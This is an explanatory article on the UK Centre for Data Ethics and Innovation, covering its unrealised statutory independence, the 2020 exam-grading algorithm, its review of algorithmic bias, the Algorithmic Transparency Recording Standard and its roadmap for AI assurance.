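# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit

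## What was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and how independent was it?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, or the Centre) was a UK government body that advised ministers on how the country should govern data and artificial intelligence. The government set it up in 2018 inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and moved it to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Ministers closed its advisory board in September 2023 and renamed the remaining team the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA, or the Unit) in February 2024. In January 2025 DSIT divided the Unit's work among other teams, which the Unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025).

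The Centre could publish reviews, draft guidance and give advice, but it had no power to compel anyone. Its value therefore depended largely on whether it was free to tell ministers things they did not want to hear. In 2018 the government promised to protect that freedom through an Act of Parliament that would fix the Centre's existence and powers, so that ministers alone could not abolish or redirect it. Ministers never introduced a bill to do this.

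### Origins and remit

The Chancellor, Philip Hammond, announced the Centre in the Autumn Budget of 22 November 2017. The British Academy (2017), the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, welcomed the news the same day. It noted that in June it had joined the Royal Society, its counterpart for the natural sciences, in calling for a national body to steward the rules on data as they developed. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) also traced the idea to the 2017 Conservative manifesto and to earlier calls from the Royal Statistical Society and the Commons Science and Technology Committee. Computer Weekly put the government's initial allocation at £9 million.

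The consultation ran for twelve weeks from June to September 2018 and drew more than 100 responses, from DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from charities, regulators and universities. The government's answer, DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), came out on 20 November and fixed the terms of reference. The Centre was to do three things:

- look ahead for risks, opportunities and gaps in regulation as new uses of data appeared;
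- work out good practice with companies and public bodies, such as standards, codes of conduct and safe ways to share data;
- advise the government, in published recommendations, on what it should change in policy or law.

DCMS insisted that the Centre would not be a regulator. Britain already had regulators for the sectors that used AI, and the Information Commissioner's Office regulated personal data across all of them. DCMS reasoned that if new powers were needed, they should probably go to an existing regulator. The Centre would point out where the rules fell short. Most respondents agreed with this approach.

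Two other new bodies started alongside the Centre, and the three were easy to confuse at the time. The Office for AI was a team of civil servants shared between DCMS and the business department. It mainly carried out the AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £0.95 billion in public and private support for the industry. The AI Council, chaired by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, brought together figures from business and academia to provide outside leadership for that effort. It lasted from 2019 until its members' terms ran out in 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Council*. Both bodies existed chiefly to help AI grow in Britain, while the Centre was the only one of the three whose main subject was the governance of AI.

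Even so, its terms of reference set aims that could conflict. The Centre had to give advice that was "independent, impartial, proportionate and evidence-based", but also consider Britain's appeal as a place to invest in data-driven technology. During the consultation, some businesses complained that the plan leaned too far towards ethics, while charities and academics worried that a body so close to industry would struggle to challenge bad practice. DCMS replied that ethics and innovation supported each other, because clear rules build trust, which helps markets grow. They often do support each other, but an independent adviser is needed for the cases where they conflict. DCMS itself conceded that conflicts of interest could arise, particularly over data sharing.

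### Independence on paper

The founding documents gave ministers considerable control over the Centre. In law it was an advisory committee of DCMS, and the department's civil servants staffed it. The chair answered to the Secretary of State for the Centre's performance, and the two had to agree its work programme every year. The government also chose the Centre's first two projects in the 2018 Budget. One was on how companies use data to shape what people see online, and the other was on algorithmic bias, a systematic skew in computed scores or predictions that produces unfair outcomes for some groups.

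Ministers had less control over the results of the Centre's work. The Centre would publish its reports, and its board members came from outside government, through open competition. In June, DCMS had proposed responding to recommendations yearly, but after respondents asked for quick replies, it promised to answer substantive ones within six months.

They had less success on reporting to Parliament. Under the June draft, the Centre would report regularly to Parliament on whether the regulation of data and AI was adequate. Under the November version, it would send an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. The November version also dropped setting high-level ethical principles from the Centre's possible activities. DCMS described its changes overall as limited.

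None of these arrangements had legal force, so the promise to put the Centre on a statutory footing mattered. In June DCMS had called this "critical" to the Centre's long-term independence and authority. It raised the possibility of making the Centre an arm's-length body and giving it a legal power to request information from companies and government departments. In November DCMS still considered a statute the best way to secure the Centre's credibility, and most consultation respondents supported one. There was a sensible case for waiting, because a trial period would show which functions were worth writing into law. But the commitment was only to legislate "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and parliamentary time.

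### The people in charge

The first chair was Roger Taylor, a former *Financial Times* journalist who had founded Dr Foster, a company that compiled data about hospitals. The UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) named eleven other members, appointed for two years. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, worked on the ethics of information. Adrian Weller was a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge and ran the AI programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Edwina Dunn had founded the customer-data company Dunnhumby. Others came from medicine, business and broadcasting regulation. Two members, Baroness Rock and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, also sat on the House of Lords committee that had just reported on AI.

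An executive director ran the Centre day to day. Oliver Buckley held the post in February 2021, when Civil Service World's *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* (2021) reported that the Centre had up to 50 staff and that DCMS was raising the post's civil service grade. Felicity Burch, who took over that August, came from the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' lobby. City A.M.'s *Government's data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead* noted that she had campaigned there for a national target on research spending.

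Taylor also chaired Ofqual, the regulator of exams in England. He held that post from December 2016 to December 2020 and chaired the Centre from July 2018, according to the UK government's official biography, *Roger Taylor*. The overlap attracted little notice for two years, until Ofqual built an algorithm.

### The exam grades of 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams and directed Ofqual to produce grades without them, keeping the overall spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model then predicted each school's spread of grades, mainly from its past results, and assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order. The teachers' estimates counted for more in very small classes, where there was too little data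 for the statistical method.

Scotland had used a similar method, and changed course after public anger shortly before the English results were due. In response, Williamson decided the same day on a new form of appeal for pupils in England, based on mock exams. A-level results came out on 13 August. Many pupils had lower grades than their teachers had given them, and some lost university places. By 17 August the government had withdrawn the model's grades and let the teachers' estimates stand.

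Taylor gave evidence to MPs on 2 September for the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He appeared with Ofqual's acting chief regulator, Dame Glenys Stacey, whom ministers had also appointed to the Centre's board. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, summarised Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Tom Hunt objected that the rule for small classes had favoured private schools, where small classes are common. Ian Mearns could not understand how a public body had tested its model so thoroughly and still failed to anticipate the backlash.

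Halfon also cited figures showing that, at grade C and above, the gap between the teachers' grades and the model's was 10.42% for pupils from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for those from richer ones. Ofqual's research director, Michelle Meadows, answered that the final grade is what affects a pupil's life, and that final grades for each group had moved only about as much as in any other year. Both claims can be true. If teachers had given poorer pupils somewhat higher grades than those pupils usually get in exams, a model tied to past results would lower their grades more and restore the old pattern, and whether that is fair depends on one's view of the old pattern.

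Taylor based his own defence on a different point, which he illustrated with a thousand pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B, so a model designed to match a normal year must give out about 200 Bs. That is accurate for the group, but each pupil can reasonably think of themselves as an A-grade student, and the 200 who lose out never sat the exam. Taylor told the committee that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept this.

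Taylor developed the argument the following year in an essay, "Is the algorithm working for us?", for the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank. In *The Interview*, a profile for the trade paper *FE Week*, Staufenberg sums it up as the difference between accuracy and legitimacy. Taylor maintained that the teachers' grades were in many ways more biased than the model's, and that people preferred them because they were higher. He thought policymakers should have let grades rise and paid for more university places. If people took comfort in believing that the algorithm had malfunctioned, he argued, they would miss the lesson that citizens will not let a prediction decide their future.

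The distinction is a good one, but it is a weaker defence of Ofqual than Taylor needed. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual's statute required it to award grades that were valid, kept standards steady and commanded public confidence. Legitimacy was therefore one of its legal duties, and the Education Committee had already sent a strongly worded warning in July. The model's accuracy was also open to criticism. Ofqual knew that the model would misjudge high achievers in weak schools, about 0.2% of pupils by the estimate that one MP cited, and left them to the appeals process. Ofqual also made outside scrutiny difficult. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help but felt that Ofqual's confidentiality terms were too strict for it to take part. Taylor told Staufenberg that publishing the model would have encouraged schools to game it, but Staufenberg objected that showing it to expert statisticians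 is not the same as publishing it.

Ofqual, however, had advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams or, failing that, to delay them, with calculated grades as the worst option. Taylor said that Williamson announced the cancellation of exams without consulting Ofqual further.

The affair also helps to show what a statutory footing can do, because Ofqual had one. Taylor explained that Ofqual could refuse a minister's direction if it plainly contradicted Ofqual's legal duties. Yet on Saturday 15 August, hours after Ofqual had published rules for the mock-exam appeals, Williamson telephoned to say they did not match government policy. The board met at about ten that night, and Ofqual took the rules down. Halfon asked why it had not said no. Taylor insisted that Ofqual had acted "with full independence" and had wanted to avoid two contradictory public statements. An Act of Parliament gives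 a body grounds to refuse, which the Centre lacked, but the body must still be willing to use them.

### The end of the statutory promise

In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics in public office, supported having the Centre advise regulators on AI. It recommended that ministers first clarify the Centre's purpose and then give it an "independent statutory footing". The committee's 2024 *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* update reprinted that wording.

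The House of Lords also wanted the Centre to do more. In 2018 its AI committee asked the Office for AI to work with the Centre on finding gaps in regulation, according to the law firm CMS's *AI in the UK*. In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee followed up by asking the Centre to set national standards for the ethical development and use of AI, according to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). It also urged that the Centre be put on a statutory footing. The committee was not entirely detached from the Centre, since Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford had joined its hearings while serving on the Centre's board. Taylor was more guarded. In evidence for the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), he said that the various AI bodies were coordinating well and that time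 would show what institutions the country needed in the long run.

Ministers did not reject the idea at first. They replied to the Lords on 22 February 2021 in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government non committal on select committees recommendations regarding AI* noted that, on the Centre's future functions, ministers pointed to a consultation already under way on the National Data Strategy, the government's plan for making better use of data. That consultation had asked about the Centre's statutory status. In May 2021, the Centre's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) still said only that DCMS would release more detail in the coming period.

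In a written statement on 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, said that the Centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and that the government had no plans "at this time" to give it statutory status (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The statement also ended the requirement for the Centre to report to Parliament separately from DCMS.

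Whittingdale's reason was that the Centre would have a new primary role, "operationalising government's data and AI policy". On that view, a team that carries out policy needs no more independence than any other part of a department. This follows if one accepts the new role, but it resolves the 2018 question of how to protect an adviser on gaps in regulation only by removing most of the advisory role. Whittingdale cited an internal review and the public consultation in support of the change, but did not report what respondents had said about a statute.

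The decision drew little attention. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords AI committee, opened a debate on the follow-up report in May 2022. He recalled the call for a statutory footing but did not mention that ministers had rejected it eight months earlier (Hansard, 2022). In September 2023 a former senior official told Recorded Future News that people had at first wondered whether the Centre would get a statute or become an arm's-length body, and that "the assumption was that was where we were headed" (The Record, *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*). By the end the Centre had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and the official said the later ones "weren't invested in what we were doing". This is one anonymous recollection, but it fits the written record, in which each new set of ministers inherited a promise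 made by others.

When the Committee on Standards in Public Life surveyed regulators in 2023, some still wanted the kind of adviser the committee had in mind. The Office for Statistics Regulation said such a body would help it, and the nursing regulator wanted a shared pool of AI experts. DSIT told the committee that the Centre's main role was to develop tools and techniques for responsible adoption.

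### A new board and a new job

Whittingdale's statement also changed the board's membership. The government had been looking for a new chair since at least May 2021, when Computer Weekly reported its plans for a "refreshed board". It had not found one by September, so Dunn, the deputy chair, became interim chair. Weller, Rock and the data scientist Richard Sargeant stayed on. The Centre's minutes of the new board's first meeting, on 27 October 2021, no longer list Floridi among those attending. The newcomers included Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and formerly policy director at OpenAI. Several others had direct experience of public services, including Eddie Copeland, who helped London boroughs with technology, and Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who chaired the data ethics committee of West Midlands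 Police.

The Centre moved from reviewing policy towards giving practical help to organisations that wanted to use data and AI. Burch introduced the new remit in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK*. The Centre's partners now included councils, transport bodies, recruiters and social care providers, and staff tried out governance methods with them on live projects. Dunn (2023), in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, named "an increased focus on private sector innovation" among her priorities as chair. The change had some merit, because by 2020 there were plenty of ethical principles for AI but very few people who could show a council or an employer how to apply them, as witnesses had told the Lords. However, the Centre now spent its time helping to deliver policies that it had been set up to examine.

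In 2018 DCMS had wanted even the interim Centre to develop "its own identity and voice". When Dunn left in January 2023, she wrote with evident pride of the Centre as "a key part of DCMS". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former director at Amazon, succeeded her, also as interim chair, until September. The government never appointed a permanent successor to Taylor.

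## What did its reviews say about algorithms, and did government act?

The Centre did its most substantial advisory work under Taylor, before ministers shifted its focus to delivery. The largest piece, the *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, came out on 27 November 2020, three months after the exam-grading row, and made 17 recommendations. The government later acted on much of the recommendation about openness in the public sector, but did less about the one on equality law.

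### How the Centre studied bias

The Centre chose recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, four sectors where organisations make life-changing decisions about many people and where human decision-makers had a record of bias. It put out a call for evidence and interviewed companies that built or used algorithmic tools in finance and recruitment. Faculty, a British AI company, compared technical methods for reducing bias, and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, studied how the police used data. The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed the public.

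The polling happened to take place both before and after the exam results. Beforehand, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithmic systems to support decisions about them, and 19% of those people objected in principle. By October, awareness had risen to 62% and objection to 23%. That is a small shift after a national scandal, and it fits poorly with Taylor's conclusion that citizens will not let a prediction decide their future. But Deltapoll had asked about a "fair and accurate" algorithm that helps to make a decision. Pupils who marched against Ofqual's model thought it was neither, so the poll is weak evidence of how many people would accept a real system whose fairness they doubted.

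### Judging the whole decision

In the review, the Centre mainly argued for judging the whole process that leads to a decision, because studying the algorithm alone will miss much of the bias. Bias can enter when people choose what a model should predict and which data it learns from, and when other people decide how far to follow its output. For example, a model that learns from a mostly male workforce may favour men, and a manager may trust the model's score only when it matches a hunch.

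In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that a British medical school had discriminated through a computer program that chose applicants for interview. The program marked down women and people with non-European names. Its designers had built it to copy the school's human selectors, and its decisions matched theirs 90–95% of the time, so scrapping it would have left biased selectors in place. The school nevertheless admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools. The Centre thought that probably nobody would have proved the selectors' bias if the program had not recorded it in a form that investigators could examine.

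The Centre found the evidence unclear and declined to say whether algorithms were more or less biased than people. A tester can change one detail of an application and see whether a model's answer changes, which is hard to do reliably with a human. But a model repeats its mistakes at scale. If many employers buy the same tool for sifting CVs, it could reject an applicant at all of them for the same irrelevant reason. If that reason is something like an accent, the Equality Act 2010 offers no obvious remedy, because accent is not a protected characteristic (one of the traits the Act covers, such as race or sex).

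### Conflicting definitions of fairness

The designers of a model have to choose a definition of "fair", a word an interview panel can leave vague, and reasonable definitions conflict. The Centre gave the example of a bank that wants to treat men and women equally. It could lend to both at the same overall rate, or at the same rate among people on the same income. Since men in Britain earn more on average, a bank that takes income into account cannot do both.

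To illustrate the conflict, suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay it. Suppose the bank can also tell exactly which applicants would repay.

- If the bank approves exactly those who would repay, it makes no mistakes, but the approval rates are 80% and 50%.
- If it approves 65 people in each group, the rates are equal. However, it must now reject 15 good borrowers in the first group and accept 15 people in the second who will default.

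Under the first policy, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of people who would not repay. Statisticians call this equalised odds. The second policy satisfies demographic parity, which means that the groups have equal approval rates. When the groups repay at different rates, even a lender that could predict perfectly who would repay cannot meet both criteria.

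Real lenders lack that foresight, which creates another conflict. Suppose the bank's model finds 90% of the good borrowers in each group, and 90% of the people it approves in each group repay. An approval is equally reliable for both groups. The bank approves 72 good borrowers and 8 defaulters in the first group, and 45 good borrowers and 5 defaulters in the second. But the first group had only 20 likely defaulters, so 40% of them got a loan, compared with 10% of the 50 in the second group.

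The Centre's review used COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, as a case study. The dispute over the tool involves similar arithmetic. A given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's ethnicity. Yet the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Both findings can be true if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour.

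The Centre concluded that somebody has to choose between definitions case by case, and that organisations should not leave the choice to their data scientists. This is right, but the Centre acknowledged that no clear framework, legal or otherwise, existed for choosing. An employer who took its advice would still need to know which choices the law allowed.

### Measuring bias and correcting it lawfully

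An organisation can measure the gap between two groups only if it knows who belongs to each. Many firms avoided collecting data on race, disability or religion, and some believed that leaving such data out of a model made the model fair. The Centre explained in the review that this often fails because a model will find substitutes for the missing data, such as postcode, which can partly stand in for race. A firm that has no data on race cannot tell when this happens.

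The Data Protection Act 2018 expressly allows organisations to process sensitive data to monitor equality, but not to use it to make decisions about individuals. Several organisations wrongly told the Centre that data protection law prevented them from collecting the data. There was better reason to worry that customers might ask why an insurer wanted to know their religion, or that a company might uncover evidence of its own past discrimination. Under the Equality Act, once outcomes suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate.

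Correcting a bias is legally harder than measuring it. The Equality Act generally forbids treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. In the loan example, a bank that set a lower threshold for one sex to approve 65 men and 65 women would risk breaking the law. The Centre thought that rebalancing a model's training data was more likely to be acceptable, since it does not single out any applicant. It could give no general answer for the many techniques between these two. Many of the available software tools posed a further legal risk because American developers had written them for a legal system that permits more affirmative action.

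In Recommendation 10, the Centre asked the government to issue guidance on what the Equality Act requires of organisations that use algorithms, including which data they may collect and which corrections they may make. In Recommendation 11, it asked the government to consider new regulations or an amendment to the Act if the guidance left organisations without lawful ways to correct bias. The Centre called it "unacceptable" that an organisation might have to look for bias and then be unable to deal with what it found.

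### Policing

Alexander Babuta and Marion Oswald, who later joined the Centre's board, wrote RUSI's study for the Centre on policing, the sector where errors could do the most harm. According to the bias review, 12 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to forecast where crime would happen. A few also scored individuals. Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool sorted people by how likely they were to commit a violent or non-violent offence within two years.

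Part of the danger came from the data. Home Office figures showed that officers were 9.7 times more likely to stop and search people who identified as Black than white people. A model trained on such records may send more officers to the same places, where they make more arrests, which then seem to confirm the forecast. The Centre had no evidence that any British police algorithm was racially biased in this way. It also found little evidence that the tools worked. One senior officer described police data projects as "a patchwork quilt", and RUSI's interviewees complained mainly that nobody had issued national guidance on the tools.

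The Centre recommended that the Home Office decide which national body was responsible for setting standards. It also advised police forces to treat an algorithm's output as intelligence, with a rating of its uncertainty. Officers are used to weighing doubtful intelligence, so this was a sensible way to discourage them from taking a score as fact. In 2023 police chiefs agreed a national covenant of principles for using AI, which partly met the demand for a common approach.

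### Guidance or a new Act?

The Centre judged that Britain did not yet need a new regulator or new primary legislation for algorithmic bias. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for a regulator for algorithms. The Centre replied in the review that lending, hiring and policing raise different problems, and that the bodies already overseeing each field understand its problems best. It also feared that a separate law for algorithms would set one standard of discrimination for computers and another for people. It preferred that the government explain the existing law and regulators enforce it, and that legislation be reconsidered if this failed.

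Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research charity, was one of three independent advisers to the review and supported its findings. But in IFOW's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), released on the day the review was published, she argued that voluntary guidance and self-regulation had already failed and that even statutory guidance would not work. IFOW wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act that would require those who built or used algorithms at work to assess their effects on equality in advance and make reasonable adjustments to prevent harm. Thomas also regretted that the Centre had not extended its proposed transparency duty to private companies.

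The Centre's point about double standards is a good reason not to write a second definition of discrimination, but it is a weaker argument against Thomas's proposal, which was mostly a duty to check. Public bodies already had such a duty. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken the Public Sector Equality Duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had shown that it was. Private employers have no equivalent duty, and a law could have given them one without changing what counts as discrimination.

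Thomas's remedy also had a weakness, because it relied heavily on impact assessments. The Centre had found that organisations usually completed these once, at the start or end of a project, and did not return to them as the system changed. An Act would have made more organisations complete assessments, but somebody would still have had to check them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act, had no programme of work specifically on data-driven technology at the time. The Centre's recommendation that the EHRC build its capacity to investigate algorithms mattered under either approach.

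### What became of the equality recommendations

In 2022 the EHRC published guidance on how public bodies should meet the equality duty when they use AI. This helped councils and government departments, but recommendation 10 was broader. Private lenders and employers, which the duty does not bind, had also wanted to know which corrections were lawful.

The Centre returned to the shortage of data in June 2023. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* examined two ways for a company to test for bias without asking its customers for sensitive details, both of which the Centre had raised in 2020. A trusted intermediary could hold the data and run the tests, or the company could infer a trait from other information, such as ethnicity from a name. Neither was a ready solution in 2023. Few intermediaries offered such a service, and inference, though easier, could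 misclassify people, many of whom would object to a company guessing their ethnicity.

In October 2023 the Centre launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge with the funding agency Innovate UK. It paid for projects on bias in real systems, with advice from the EHRC and the data protection regulator. The four winners in 2024 worked on higher education, finance, CV screening and predicting cardiac arrest in hospital. Such projects can give other organisations examples to copy, but they cannot settle the question the Centre had put to ministers about what the Equality Act permits.

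### The transparency standard

Recommendation 16 had the clearest result. In it, the Centre asked the government to require all public bodies to publish information about any algorithm that significantly influences significant decisions about people. They would have to explain why they chose the algorithm, what type it was, how they used it and what they had done to ensure fair treatment.

In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools. The Centre developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, the government's team for digital standards. IAPP's *UK CDDO, CDEI create Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* credits both bodies with creating the website where the records appear.

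The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary at first. Its developers tested the template in the first half of 2022, and their account on OECD OPSI, an international database of public-sector innovations, mentions six published records from these pilots, which came from central administrations, police forces and regulators. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use the standard, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Departments were still slow to comply, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025.

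Progress came once the government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. It met this target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, and by April 2026 the total had reached 125 records. The article dates the duty to publish to 2025, while the technology minister Ian Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, dates it to the announcement of February 2024. The records suggest that the duty had little practical effect before 2025.

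The requirement is a government policy with no Act behind it, so a later government could drop it without asking Parliament. Ian Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, explained that the government enforces it through control of spending. A team that wants money for a relevant tool must first commit to publishing a record. This gives officials a strong reason to comply on new projects, but less reason when a tool needs no new money. Murray also confirmed that nobody keeps a central count of the AI tools in use across departments, so the share covered by the 125 records is unknown.

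The duty is also narrower than the one the Centre proposed. It binds departments, along with any of their agencies and other public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. The guidance only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part, so councils and police forces can still publish nothing. Local government and policing were the two public services the Centre had examined for bias. The government has said it intends to extend the requirement over time. Bodies can also withhold details that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a system.

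### Online targeting and the shorter studies

The Centre's other founding project, the *Review of online targeting*, came out in February 2020. Showing someone a particular post, video or advert matters little on its own, but the effects add up. In one example, which the Centre repeated in the bias review, systems built to get the most engagement for a given cost showed job adverts more often to men, because women were more expensive to advertise to. The Centre wanted the planned regulator for online harms to oversee targeting under a statutory code and to have the power to demand information from platforms. It also recommended that platforms give independent researchers secure access to data and keep public archives of certain adverts, including political ones.

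Much of this resembles later law. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from platforms, and requires them to assess how their algorithms spread illegal content and content harmful to children. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme to give researchers access to platforms' data. Neither Act requires public archives of political adverts. The government had proposed an online safety regulator in 2019, before the Centre reported, so the review probably did more to support and refine that plan than to start it.

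The Centre also published snapshot papers, which were short guides to new technologies, on deepfakes, smart speakers, AI in personal insurance and facial recognition. For the *AI Barometer*, in 2020 and 2021, it asked panels of experts to rank the opportunities and risks of AI in different sectors. This was the closest it came to the regular scanning for gaps that its terms of reference had promised. During the pandemic it kept a public list of how organisations were using data and AI against COVID-19. When it reviewed the list in 2021, it found that ordinary data analysis had played a far larger role than AI. Its polling from the same period suggested that public support for such uses depended most on whether people trusted the rules governing them.

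## How was AI assurance meant to work, and which other tools did the Centre build?

In the bias review, the Centre had asked organisations to check their algorithms. Few had the skills, and the public had little reason to believe an organisation that vouched for its own algorithms. From 2021 the Centre therefore put much of its effort into AI assurance, which means measuring and evaluating an AI system and communicating the result so that others can judge whether to trust it. It wanted Britain to have an industry of independent checkers, much as it has an accountancy profession. By late 2026 the industry existed, but customers still had no reliable way to judge the quality of a checker's work.

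### The reasoning behind the roadmap

The Centre published its plan, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, on 8 December 2021, along with an extended version. The roadmap starts by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. People may trust an untrustworthy system and come to harm, or distrust a trustworthy one and lose its benefits. The Centre wanted "justified trust", where people rely on a system because they have good evidence that it works.

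An employer buying software, a regulator or a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether the system is any good, so somebody has to evaluate it reliably. The Centre called this the information problem. There is also a communication problem, because the people who do know, usually the developers, have to explain what they know to people who lack their expertise. This is harder because developers profit when their systems look good. The Centre concluded that in many cases only an independent check would be convincing.

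Financial audit deals with similar problems. Investors cannot go through a company's books, so an outside accountant tests the accounts against agreed rules and gives an opinion that investors can understand. Product certification similarly saves shoppers from having to test a kettle before they buy it. The Centre adopted accountancy's list of what an audit needs: three parties (the organisation under scrutiny, the checker and the person relying on the result), a defined subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a conclusion.

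The comparison between AI auditing and accounting is weakest on criteria, because AI auditors in 2021 had no commonly accepted standards like the rules accountants share. The Centre conceded that the AI auditors' work was closer to giving advice.

The roadmap was also an industrial policy. The Centre pointed to Britain's cyber security industry, which in 2019 employed 43,000 people and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy, and hoped that AI assurance would grow in the same way.

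### What each technique can establish

The Centre described a range of assurance techniques, from those that rely on expert judgement to those that rely on mathematical proof, and did not think any single one was enough.

| Technique | What the checker does | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, privacy or human rights | Which harms are plausible, and what the organisation plans to do about them | Whether the harms will happen |
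| Bias audit | Compares a system's data and results across groups | How large the gaps between groups are | Whether a gap is fair or lawful |
| Compliance audit | Compares an organisation's conduct with its own policies or the law | Whether it followed the rules | Whether the rules prevent harm |
| Performance testing | Runs the system against set benchmarks | Whether it meets them under test conditions | Whether they are the right benchmarks for the job |
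| Conformity assessment | Tests, inspects or certifies a product before it goes on sale | Whether it meets the stated requirements at that point | How it will behave after changes or in a new setting |
| Certification | Attests, as an independent body, that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | That it met the standard when assessed | Very little, if there is no agreed standard |
| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that software satisfies a precise requirement | That the requirement holds | Anything that resists precise definition, such as fairness |

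A system can pass every performance test and still be unsafe if its requirements are wrong. The Centre noted that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from errors in coding or testing. It therefore wanted organisations to combine tests with assessments of how and where they would use a system.

### A CV-screening tool, from developer to regulator

Suppose a company trains a tool on past hiring decisions and sells it to employers, who use it to rank CVs. The company starts with performance testing and finds that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of a set of old applications. This shows that the tool can copy human decisions, as the medical school's program did in the 1980s, but not that those decisions were good.

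The developer then pays an outside firm for a bias audit. The auditor runs the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women through the tool, which shortlists 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The women's rate of 14% is 70% of the men's rate of 20%. American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, but British equality law has no fixed threshold, so the auditor can report the gap but cannot tell from the ratio whether the tool is lawful. To find the cause of the gap, the auditor needs access to the model and its training data, which the developer may refuse to protect trade secrets.

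The employer who receives the audit has to decide whether the findings apply to its own vacancies. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, makes the general point that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test and how far its results carry over to another setting. A haulage firm can learn little about how a tool treats drivers from an audit based on applicants for office jobs. The employer should therefore carry out its own impact assessment, asking for example whether the tool penalises people for career gaps caused by illness, and should keep checking the results once the tool is in use. If the tool discriminates, a rejected applicant can bring a claim against the employer, whatever the auditor concluded.

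Regulators are the last to get involved. The Information Commissioner's Office can audit how the employer uses personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate discrimination, but neither has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. A good audit of the tool would give them evidence. It could also help applicants, but only if someone tells them that software ranked their CVs.

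The Centre predicted that developers and employers would each want the other to be accountable. Five years later, the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations are often less powerful than the developers and worse placed to spot the risks. In the example, the employer carries the legal risk even though the developer controls the evidence.

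### Six priorities and a deadline

The Centre named six areas that needed work:

- demand, because companies mainly bought checks on whatever threatened their reputation;
- the market, which was small, fragmented and geared to the needs of developers;
- standards, above all for measuring bias and other risks and for managing AI within an organisation;
- a profession, with some way of "checking the checkers";
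- regulation, where the Centre wanted regulators to turn their concerns into requirements that somebody could test;
- independent research, for which companies would have to open up their systems.

If all this happened, Britain would have "a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", or by December 2026. The Centre set no figures for the target. It is fairly easy to judge from the size of the market whether it is thriving, but judging whether it is effective would require knowing whether its checks catch faulty systems.

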